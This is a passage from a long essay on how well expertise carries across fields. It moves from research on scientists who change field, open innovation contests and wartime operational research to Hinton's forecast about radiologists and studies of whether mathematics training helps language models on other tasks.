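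Inventors show the same pattern in 1.7 million American patents. For patents that belong to listed companies, Hill and colleagues also measured success without citations, using the change in the company's share price on the day the patent office issued the patent. Patents further from the inventor's earlier work added less value. Later patents also cite scientific papers less often when those papers are further from the researcher's earlier work. Neither measure shows directly whether an invention worked, but both are closer to measuring practical success than citations in scientific papers are.

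Counting only published papers leaves out the ones that journals rejected. Hill and colleagues therefore traced 1.07 million preprints, manuscripts that researchers post online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest did. If two-thirds of high-pivot manuscripts get published, and 2.2 per cent of the published ones are high-impact, then a high-pivot manuscript has a chance of roughly

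2/3 × 2.2% ≈ 1.5%.

The pandemic drew many researchers into an unfamiliar subject at once. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 papers about COVID-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. Citations had not had time to build up, so they judged each paper by the usual success of the journal that accepted it. The COVID-19 papers did better than average, but they did less well the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. This pattern held in about 60 per cent of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90 per cent for the other papers. Some of these fields had produced only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise.

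### Is the work worse, or only less noticed?

A newcomer's papers might do badly because readers in the new field don't know her name. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author from the same year and field, or even the same journal, so the audience was much the same. The penalty remained. Reputation could still explain part of it, because a journal's readers may know someone for one topic and ignore her on another, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

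*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) includes one evaluator's review of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper. The evaluator praised the data but worried that the rewards of a pivot might come later, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that journals were a poor stand-in for fields. The first and last concerns now have fairly good answers. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, and they still found one when they sorted references into 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals.

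The evaluator also thought that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and this criticism is harder to answer. Citations don't measure what an author learned by writing a paper. The usual measure also compares each paper with the author's work from the previous three years, so a physicist who stays in hospital research soon stops counting as a newcomer. Her second and third years there might go very well without reducing the penalty. Dashun Wang, who led the work with Benjamin Jones, told Physics World that changing direction is costly "at least initially".

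People who change field before they have become specialists seem to face different difficulties. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), doctoral students who had made an average-sized change of field graduated at a rate about 11 per cent lower, at any given time, than those who had not changed. But they had as many early publications, and these were cited as often. This may be because they had less expertise to leave behind, or because universities had admitted only the more promising of them, since applicants who wanted to change field were slightly less likely to get a place.

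Wang recommends that institutions pair researchers who change field with established scholars in the new one. That seems sensible, given how much the builders of the TEA laser needed to talk to people who had already built one, but it may not be enough to remove the penalty for changing field. Teams with new co-authors wrote higher-impact papers overall, but the penalty persisted within those teams.

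### When outsiders win

In 2001, the company InnoCentive began publishing scientific problems that other firms had failed to solve, with a cash prize for each. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems, from 26 firms. The average prize was about $30,000. Anyone could register, and the firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

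| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Registered with the site | up to 80,000 |
| Downloaded at least one full problem | 14,659 |
| Submitted a solution | 993 |
| Won a prize | 59 |
| Submitted a solution and completed the survey | 320, including 39 winners |

Firms accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or about 30 per cent. That is impressive because most of the firms had already tried to solve the problems themselves, some for several years.

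Some of the winners worked in fields far from the problem's own. One firm had seen an unexplained pathology in a drug study, and toxicologists inside and outside the firm couldn't say what it meant. A protein crystallographer solved the problem within weeks, using methods common in her own field. Jeppesen and Lakhani explain such cases by arguing that a problem's difficulty depends on how people represent it. A circle of radius 5 around the origin is r = 5 if points are described by distance and angle, but x² + y² = 25 if they are described by two perpendicular axes. A straight line can be easier to describe with the perpendicular axes.

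The claim that distance helps in general depends on the scientists who answered the survey, not on all 12,000 or so whose data went into the analysis. Entrants rated the problem from 1, inside their field of expertise, to 7, outside it. Jeppesen and Lakhani estimate that each step towards 7 raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent. If they mean odds, going from 1 to 7 would multiply the odds by only 1.033⁶ ≈ 1.22. They may well mean percentage points, in which case the chance of winning would rise by about 20 points, a large increase given that only 12 per cent of respondents had won. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2006), an earlier analysis of the same contests, puts the increase at 10 per cent for a problem completely outside the entrant's field.

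The evidence for any effect is weak. The estimate of 3.3 per cent was based on only 39 winners and was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The unadjusted correlation between a problem's distance from a person's field and winning was 0.09. People also rated this distance themselves, after they knew whether they had won. A winner might remember the problem as further from her field than it had seemed, because that makes a better story.

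Jeppesen and Lakhani defend the ratings on the grounds that most entrants had doctorates and had spent about 43 hours on their solutions, so they should know where their expertise ended. Another available measure, which did not depend on memory, was whether the scientific interests people listed when they registered matched the discipline InnoCentive listed for each problem. A match made no significant difference to who won. A list of interests is a cruder measure than a considered rating, but a large advantage from being an outsider should probably have shown up there as well.

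### How both results can be true

The average entrant placed the problem at 2.9 on the seven-point scale, where 4 marks the boundary of their field. Most entrants were therefore not far from their own field, and Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against extending the result to experts from vastly different fields. They suspect that success rises with distance only up to a point and then falls, and that people beyond that point never entered.

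In the contests, other people also did much of the work that theorists find hardest. The firm had already defined the problem, and InnoCentive's staff helped write it up in two or three pages, including the test a solution had to pass. In 42 per cent of cases, solvers only had to submit a solution on paper, and the firm would try it out. Nobody does this work for the physicist in the hospital, who has to find out what is causing the queue and then persuade people to act on her answer.

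A contest also keeps only the best entry. Suppose 200 outsiders each have a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, and 10 insiders each have a 5 per cent chance. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one person in each group succeeds is

outsiders: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

insiders: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The firm should publish its problem, even though each insider is five times as likely to solve it as each outsider. The true figure for the insiders may be even lower, because people with the same training tend to fail in the same way. Lakhani and colleagues found some support for this in the contests. Problems were more likely to be solved when they attracted people with more varied interests, and the number of entries made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for that variety.

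This arithmetic explains why a firm gains by asking many outsiders, but not why an individual outsider who enters should be more likely to win than an insider who enters. For that, people must be choosing which problems to attempt. Suppose a chemistry problem reaches 1,000 outsiders and 100 chemists, again with invented numbers:

| | Outsiders | Chemists |
|---|---|---|
| See the problem | 1,000 | 100 |
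| Enter | 20 | 60 |
| Win | 2 | 3 |
| Winners among those who enter | 10% | 5% |
| Winners among those who see the problem | 0.2% | 3% |

Most of the chemists enter because the problem is in their field, while the outsiders enter only if they happen to recognise something, as the crystallographer did. A randomly chosen chemist is fifteen times as likely to win as a randomly chosen outsider, but someone who looked only at the entries would conclude that outsiders are twice as good.

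Something like this may have happened. On average, about 241 people read each problem in full, but only 10 sent in a solution. Of the winners, 72.5 per cent said they had based their solution partly or wholly on one that they or someone else had already developed. Women who read a problem were less likely than men to enter, but 7 of the 32 women surveyed had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may have entered only when they were very confident. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the people who hesitate most before entering are the ones with good solutions.

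The firms had selected the problems too, publishing those that their own specialists had failed to solve. Insiders had therefore often tried the methods they knew best. An outsider with a new method has a better chance on such a problem than on one where nobody has yet tried the obvious methods.

Contestants can ignore problems that their existing methods don't fit. Scientists who change fields also choose their new subject, and some must have noticed that an old method fits it, but the move commits them to a series of problems, including many that the old method doesn't fit.

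### Chemists and the Soviet harvest

In *Problem-Solving Skill in the Social Sciences*, James Voss and colleagues (1983) gave specialists and outsiders a problem they had not chosen. They asked participants to imagine that they were in charge of Soviet agriculture and had to increase harvests after several poor years. The participants included political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, students, and academic chemists, and all of them talked through their answers aloud.

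The problem is ill-structured, and the specialists treated it that way. They tended to start by identifying why harvests were poor, drawing on the history of Soviet farming, the climate and how the government worked. They often settled on a broad cause, such as too little investment, then argued for a remedy and considered what might make it fail.

The chemists answered much more like the students. They tended to go quickly to solutions, often naming several separate causes and suggesting a remedy for each. They might propose better fertiliser or more tractors without asking whether a farm manager would have any reason to use them well. They gave relatively few arguments for their proposals.

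The chemists had scientific training and were presumably very able, but they still did not reason like the specialists. This counts against the idea that such training teaches a general way to tackle difficult problems. The chemists probably did not know enough about the field to see which questions to ask. Similarly, a physicist may not know that delays at a hospital's pharmacy are keeping its beds occupied.

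The study was small, and Voss and colleagues analysed how people reasoned, not whether their plans would have worked. A specialist's well-argued answer can still fail. The Soviet government had to import grain even though it had many agricultural specialists.

### Physicists against submarines

The best-known success of scientists outside their field began in 1941, when German submarines were sinking large numbers of ships on their way to Britain. The physicist Patrick Blackett, known for his work on cosmic rays, joined the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command that March and moved to the Admiralty the following year. He and his colleagues looked for ways to improve military operations by studying records of them, which came to be called operational research.

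One of his colleagues, the physicist E. J. Williams, studied depth charges, bombs that explode at a chosen depth under water. Aircraft crews set them to explode at 100 feet because a submarine usually spotted an aircraft about two minutes before the attack and could dive to about that depth in the time.

The calculation was correct, but it applied to submarines that had been under water for most of those two minutes. They could have turned in any direction, so the crew had little idea where to aim. The crew could aim well only if the submarine was still on the surface or had just gone under. A charge had to explode within about 20 feet of a submarine to sink it, so one that exploded at 100 feet was far too deep to sink a submarine near the surface.

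Williams recommended a setting of 25 feet. The existing fuses didn't go that shallow, so Coastal Command had to start with 50 feet and reached 25 only in 1942. In one widely quoted set of figures, attacks on submerged submarines had the following results:

| Setting | Sunk | Damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| 25 feet | 7% | 11% | 18% |

The total hardly changed, but the share of submarines that sank rose sevenfold. The new setting may not account for all of the increase, because crews were also gaining experience and the RAF introduced a more powerful explosive in the same period.

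At the Admiralty, Blackett's group turned to convoys, the groups of merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic with warships to protect them. The Admiralty preferred convoys of about 40 ships and did not allow more than 60, since a large convoy seemed to offer a larger target. Blackett describes in *Studies of War* (1962) what the records for 1941 and 1942 showed. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships had 32 on average and lost 2.5 per cent of them, while larger convoys had 54 on average and lost 1.1 per cent. The number of ships lost per convoy was therefore

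small convoys: 32 × 0.025 = 0.8

large convoys: 54 × 0.011 ≈ 0.6.

A convoy lost roughly the same number of ships whatever its size, so putting the same ships into fewer, larger convoys should save many of them.

Because the pattern in these figures could have been a coincidence, Blackett's group looked for a reason for it before he recommended larger convoys. They found several. Submarines were about as likely to find a small convoy as a large one, and a submarine that got through could sink only a few ships, however many were there. Its chance of getting through depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's edge, and the edge grows more slowly than the number of ships. If two convoys of the same size and shape merge into one of that shape, with the same spacing between ships, the area doubles but the edge grows only by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. Both sets of escorts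 now guard that edge, so each mile has 2 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 1.41 times as many escorts as before.

The Admiralty began to allow larger convoys in the spring of 1943, and in May the German navy withdrew most of its submarines from the North Atlantic. By then the Allies had also gained more escorts, better radar and longer-range aircraft, so it is hard to say how many ships the larger convoys saved.

### Was it the physics?

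Very little of this was physics. Williams needed to know how close a depth charge must be to do damage, but the rest of his argument was about what a crew could see. The convoy argument needed only school geometry. Physics was more relevant to another of the group's suggestions, painting the aircraft white underneath so that submarines would spot them later against a bright sky.

Statistical habits probably mattered more. Before he joined Coastal Command, Blackett had worked with Britain's anti-aircraft gunners. Guns on the coast seemed to need only about half as many shells as guns inland to bring down an aeroplane, because the coastal gunners were claiming too many hits. On land, someone could look for the wreckage, but nobody could check a claim that a plane had fallen into the sea. People had come up with ingenious theories to explain the difference before the overcounting was discovered.

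The physicist Patrick Blackett wrote during the Second World War that operational research had more in common with biology or economics than with most of physics, because the data were limited and many things varied at once. Coastal Command's researchers included the embryologist C. H. Waddington and the geneticist Cecil Gordon, who found ways to get more flying hours from the same aircraft by reorganising their maintenance. Their work is consistent with the finding by Lehman and colleagues that graduate students in fields where evidence varies from case to case improved at statistical reasoning. It is less clear why physicists also did so well, though those who had worked with noisy measurements, as Blackett had, may have learned similar habits.

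None of this would have helped much without access to data and commanders. The scientists worked at headquarters, where they could read the report of each attack, ask crews what had happened and talk to people who could order a change. Blackett was also partly an insider. He had trained as a naval officer and fought at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, so he already knew how ships worked and how to talk to admirals. He was exceptionally able too, and won a Nobel Prize in 1948.

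The officers had the same reports and knew far more about the sea, yet they had not found these answers, so access to the reports can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps they lacked the statistical training, or perhaps they had no time to study a year's worth of reports. To tell these explanations apart, the Admiralty would have had to give equally able lawyers or historians the same desks, data and free time.

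The successes are also easy to remember. In 1942, Frederick Lindemann, a physicist and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, estimated how many German homes British bombers could destroy. According to C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961), Blackett thought the figure was six times too high, and a postwar survey found that it was ten times too high. Neither training nor access to the prime minister can explain why Blackett's estimate was closer, because Lindemann had the same kind of training and better access.

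## When should an expert, including an AI researcher, be trusted outside their field?

Winston Churchill could not easily tell that Lindemann's estimate of bomb damage was far too high, or that Blackett's was closer. Most people who rely on experts have a similar problem. They can't follow the calculation, so they have to judge the person who made it, which is hardest when that person earned their reputation in another field.

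### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat cancer. When medical researchers tested for these effects and did not find them, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes Pauling as a typical trespasser, an expert who passes judgement on a question in a field where he lacks competence. On this account, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A chemist might know how vitamin C reacts in a test tube but not know what earlier trials had found, or how to tell whether the vitamin cured a cold or the cold cleared up on its own. Expertise doesn't require being right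 about everything, and Newton was an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken.

Less clear cases than Pauling's may be more common. Ballantyne thinks experts trespass most often on "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Predicting whether a country will need fewer radiologists in ten years also takes computer science to judge what software will do, medicine to know what radiologists do, and economics to estimate how many scans people will want. A specialist in only one of these fields can give an answer that sounds complete even though it leaves out the others.

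Suppose a specialist has answered a question that draws on several fields, and then realises that another field has relevant evidence she hasn't seen. Ballantyne argues that she should become less confident, even if she knows of nothing that counts against her answer, because she has learned that she reached it in an unreliable way. A mechanic who knows that a five-minute test is reliable can skip the one that takes several hours. The specialist can't defend her answer this way, because she knows that her own field isn't enough to settle the question.

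An expert might excuse herself from learning another field by saying it has nothing to contribute. That is why an astronomer can dismiss astrology without learning to cast a horoscope, but people easily believe the same of any subject they don't know. An expert might also say that her own field's evidence settles the question, but then she has to explain why everyone is still arguing about it.

Ballantyne expects experts who make judgments outside their field to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills carry over, and he answers with research on transfer. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, which refraction made appear to be in the wrong place. When the experimenters changed the depth, those who had first heard an explanation of refraction adjusted more quickly. The boys knew that the second task also involved water, but an expert in a new field often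 doesn't know which features have stayed the same. A classical pianist who claims to play jazz can settle the matter by playing some, whereas an expert in a new field usually has no record there to show whether she is doing well.

Even if an expert's skills carry over to another field, she still lacks the evidence. "Consider other explanations" is good advice in any subject, but she, like the chemists faced with the Soviet harvests, may not know enough to think of many.

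Ballantyne predicts that most trespassers won't notice any of this. He relies on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know, because recognising a good answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. This may well describe Pauling. But Justin Kruger and David Dunning's original experiments tested students on subjects such as grammar and logic, not eminent scientists in unfamiliar fields, so the prediction goes somewhat beyond their evidence.

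Ballantyne objects to confident answers from trespassers, not to people looking into other subjects. He suggests that researchers work with a colleague from the other field who can test their ideas. He doesn't say how far a trespasser's confidence should fall.

### Neighbours and squatters

One reply to Ballantyne is that fields overlap much more than the word "trespassing" suggests. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone-marrow transplant, but the blood specialist in charge of the patient's care rejects it because the patient can't absorb enough food to be eligible. She is right to overrule a cancer specialist on cancer treatment because she knows the medicine that both fields share and knows more about this patient. On this view, how far to trust someone depends on how much of the question lies in the overlap, so a hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the legal definition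 of death but not about how to set a ventilator.

An experiment by Samuel Wineburg, which Ballantyne describes, suggests that competence declines gradually as experts move away from their specialty. Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to interpret conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did better than the other historians, but the historians as a group did better than the students.

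In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley also think that outsiders often have the relevant skills and evidence, more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they require the outsider to have a good sense of whom to defer to and how, a condition Pauling would not have met.

Much of this dispute is about who has to justify themselves. It seems reasonable to assume that a doctor's comment is worth hearing when it concerns another specialty on the same ward. But Ballantyne's suspicion is a better starting point for a physicist on her first day in the hospital, because researchers' work succeeds much less often when they move far from their own subject.

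The economics writer Noah Smith questions who gets to set a field's boundaries. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he argues that in practice a field's members decide which of them are experts, so a group can claim authority over a subject without knowing much about it and dismiss its critics as trespassers. His examples are string theory, whose supporters repeatedly promised tests that never came, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, which in his view gave very bad advice during the financial crisis. He also credits the journalist Zeynep Tufekci with being right about masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when public health agencies were wrong.

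Smith also cites research in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety equipment more comfortable. Each group thought of more novel ideas for the other groups' problems than for its own. Novel ideas may be bad, so they are most useful when someone can test them and reject most of them, as the firms on InnoCentive did.

Ballantyne has examples like Pauling, and Smith has examples like Tufekci, but neither set shows how often outsiders are right. Smith suggests a way to tell a real field from a false one. Chemists can reliably get useful results with chemicals and tell others how to do the same, while cranks can't. Philosophers and literary critics have no test this clear.

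### Who has had the chance to learn?

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost instantly, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied professionals who were confident and often wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for visible signs to indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those signs.

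A fire commander usually meets both conditions for reliable intuition, because fires follow physical laws and he soon sees whether he was right. Someone who predicts share prices or politics decades ahead does not meet both. Kahneman and Klein also warned against relying on a person's confidence, since people can feel equally sure whether or not they meet the conditions.

When these conditions fail, experts can be hardly more accurate about their own specialities than about other subjects. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports this result for tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI*, political experts who are 85 per cent confident are right only 65 to 70 per cent of the time, and the average expert does little better than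 an attentive reader of the *New York Times*.

This result complicates Ballantyne's view. If specialists can't predict the future of their own subject, their predictions deserve little more trust than an outsider's, though it doesn't follow that the outsider should be trusted.

AI researchers meet the two conditions only for some questions. A researcher who expects a change in training to improve a model can often find out within weeks whether she was right, and she may test many such predictions a year. If she predicts that an occupation will disappear, she may have to wait ten years for a single result, by which time both the software and the occupation will have changed. She may therefore have excellent judgement about the next model but be no better than a newspaper reader at predicting the future of accounting.

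### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists. According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most.

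Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, and that neither objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time because neural networks had just become very good at recognising images, and radiologists look at images.

Ten years later, hospitals are short of radiologists. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, Gans reports, citing an article by Deena Mousa. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The same article gives a forecast that the supply of American radiologists will grow by 26 per cent over the next 30 years, or about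 0.8 per cent a year.

According to the headline of Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technicians. Technicians carry out scans but don't interpret them, so this shortage isn't direct evidence about Hinton's forecast, though it is consistent with high demand for scans.

By early 2026, American regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). But most programs that interpret images look for a single condition, such as lung nodules, in a single type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work.

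AI systems aren't clearly better than radiologists at reading medical images. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón says AI reads emergency images of the chest, bones and muscles about as well as a radiologist or an emergency doctor, but less well than a radiologist who specialises in them. He says the software often flags nipples on chest X-rays as possible tumours, and he thinks that for now AI creates more work than it saves.

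Even a program that beats radiologists on average might not replace them. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that AI will still make some mistakes that people would not. He imagines a program that finds 95 per cent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 per cent. If the two missed nodules independently, together they would miss only

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent.

The real figure would be higher, because some nodules are hard for anyone to see, but a hospital could still have good reason to use both.

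### What a model can do and what a job consists of

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his recommendation to stop training radiologists, which was not. The distinction is useful but slightly generous to Hinton, since the prediction is also behind his timetable.

The recommendation could have been wrong even if the prediction had come true on time. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's working hours. They also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and decide which scans a patient needs. Suppose AI took over all the diagnosis. Hospitals could then handle the same number of scans with two-thirds as many radiologists. But if scans became cheaper and doctors ordered 50 per cent more of them, the number of radiologists they needed, compared with before, would be

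2/3 × 1.5 = 1.

They would need as many as they had at the start, assuming the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of scans. Hinton could not have worked out either the third or the 50 per cent from knowing about neural networks.

John Mongan, a radiologist who also works on AI, makes the same criticism in the Penn Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, saying that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

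Hinton largely agrees. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said he had been "way early" and gave two main reasons. Demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper scans lead to more scans. He had also generalised from one former student, who became a radiologist because he didn't much like people and chose an unusual version of the job in which he only interpreted scans.

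He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but no longer claims to know whether there will be fewer radiologists. A forecast with no date is hard to prove wrong, so he is unlikely to get the feedback that would improve his next one.

In the same interview, Hinton predicted that AI will replace all call centre workers because demand for their work is less elastic. He now considers demand, which is an improvement. But the interviewer replied that people who build these systems say AI handles the simple calls and staff spend longer on the difficult ones. Hinton may be right, but he may again have mistaken the simplest part of a job for the whole job.

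Radiologists can make the opposite mistake. Ángel Morales, who coordinates the AI committee of Spain's radiological society, told Xataka that clinical judgement can't be automated. He knows far better than Hinton what that judgement involves, but whether a future system could exercise it is partly a question about AI. Radiologists also have a stake in the answer.

Gans sees the survival of radiology, a job that seemed clearly at risk, as a reason to be more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere. That may be too hopeful, because regulation and insurance protect radiologists much more than call-centre workers. Developers need new approval when they retrain a radiology model, insurers are reluctant to cover AI diagnosis without a human, and European law requires a radiologist to supervise it.

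### AI researchers have also been too cautious

AI researchers have often underestimated the abilities of AI systems, although someone looking only at radiology might conclude that they exaggerate.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on many kinds of questions, how likely it was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median specialist put the chance at 8.6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One unlikely outcome doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but both groups also underestimated progress on several benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. The specialists were wrong by less, so their knowledge seems to have helped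 them within their own field.

AI researchers' forecasts about work are harder to interpret. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Some respondents may have been thinking of parts of a job that a list of tasks leaves out, but such a large gap suggests that many had no settled view about jobs. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

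AI researchers have reason to doubt their own answers about how AI will affect work. They are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and many of the things that determine those effects are not technical.

A 2026 study compared AI specialists' forecasts with those of people who know more about the economy. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. In each group, the median respondent expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but the economy to grow by only 2.5 per cent a year, compared with official forecasts of about 2 per cent. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall slightly, about as much as an ageing population would explain.

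If AI came to surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of around 4 per cent and a fall in that share from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. AI would be responsible for about half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs. That is a great many, but far fewer than Hinton's remark about radiologists would suggest if it applied to everyone.

The agreement between economists and AI specialists makes it less likely that either group has missed something obvious to the other. It isn't strong evidence that they are right, because none of them has seen an economy with such systems in it. If experts are still underestimating how fast AI improves, the second scenario may deserve more weight than they give it.

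### How to judge an outsider's claim

Courts face this problem whenever they hear expert witnesses. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often use credentials and track record to recognise an expert who is speaking outside their field. Credentials would not have settled much in Hinton's case, since his were superb but covered only part of the question. It helps to assess the claim as well as the person. The table compares Hinton's recommendation with the physicist's advice that a larger waiting room won't stop the hospital's queue from growing.

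| Question | Hinton: stop training radiologists | The physicist: a larger waiting room won't help |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the claim comes from the expert's own field? | The part about software, but not the part about hospitals | Nearly all of it: a queue grows when more people arrive than staff can treat |
| Has the expert had feedback on similar questions? | On recognising images, yes; on the future of occupations, very little | On flow, yes; on hospitals, no |
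| Do people in the field recognise the expert's description of it? | No, he described one task | The managers can check it against their records |
| How soon would anyone know that the claim was wrong? | In five to ten years | In a few days, by counting patients |
| What would it cost to act on it and be wrong? | Years of shortages, because radiologists take so long to train | A delay to some building work |

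The physicist is new to the hospital but deserves a good deal of trust here. Hinton deserved little, even though he knew more about neural networks than almost anyone. If the physicist went on to recommend fewer nurses, her answers would start to resemble his and would deserve less trust.

The last two questions matter most when nobody can answer the others. A hospital can safely try an outsider's idea if doing so is cheap and the result will soon be clear. If a health service had stopped training radiologists in 2016, it would have discovered the mistake too late to correct it quickly.

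An outsider can also make a claim easier to check by stating its assumptions. Ballantyne accepts this as a way to avoid trespassing. Hinton could have said that hospitals will soon need fewer radiologists if reading scans is a radiologist's whole job and the number of scans stays the same. Any radiologist could have told him that the first assumption was false, and an economist would have questioned the second.

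## Does training an AI model in mathematics make it better at other tasks?

Researchers can copy an AI model and train each copy differently, which they can't do with a person. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which determine how likely it is to write each next word. Researchers can train one copy on mathematics problems and another on logic puzzles, then give both the same tests. Because the copies start out identical, selection can't explain a difference between them.

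Before a model is trained on mathematics, its developer has already trained it to predict an enormous amount of text on nearly every subject, a stage called pretraining. If a copy is then trained on mathematics and gets better at chemistry, the mathematics may only have helped it use chemistry it had already learned. That would still be transfer, but a student who had never read any chemistry could not expect the same benefit.

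### Copying solutions or finding them

Developers have two main ways to train a model further. Suppose the problem is 3x + 5 = 20. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a worked solution, such as "subtract 5, divide by 3, x = 5", and the training makes it more likely to write those words. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts, a program checks whether each one gives the answer 5, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely.

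In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two training methods on copies of the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Both copies trained on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other received rewards for correct answers.

| Test (per cent correct) | Starting model | After imitation | After rewards |
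|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Health-care exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies became much better at contest mathematics. The copy that learned from rewards also improved on every other test, while the copy that imitated solutions got worse at most of them.

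Some of the gains probably have little to do with reasoning. The starting model scored 10.7 per cent on the planning questions, which are multiple-choice. With nine options or fewer, random guessing would score higher. The model may often have failed to give its answer in the required form, which either kind of training could correct.

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the change in the score by the starting score. They average these relative gains over a group of tests, then compare the group with mathematics:

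index = (average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100.

A positive index means that a model that improved at mathematics also improved on the other tests. The copy trained with rewards had an average relative gain of 1.759 on four mathematics tests and 0.516 on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, so its index for those tests was

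0.516 ÷ 1.759 × 100 ≈ 29.3.

For the copy that imitated solutions, the index was −41.2.

The sign of the index is more informative than its size. Nearly nine-tenths of the 0.516 comes from the questions about a passage, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a relative gain of 1.82. Without that test, the index would be about 5. Dividing by the gain in mathematics also exaggerates the index when that gain is small. Huan and colleagues trained another copy to imitate shorter solutions. It lost less on these four tests than the first imitator did (45 per cent on average, compared with 65), but its index was −250 because it had gained little in mathematics.

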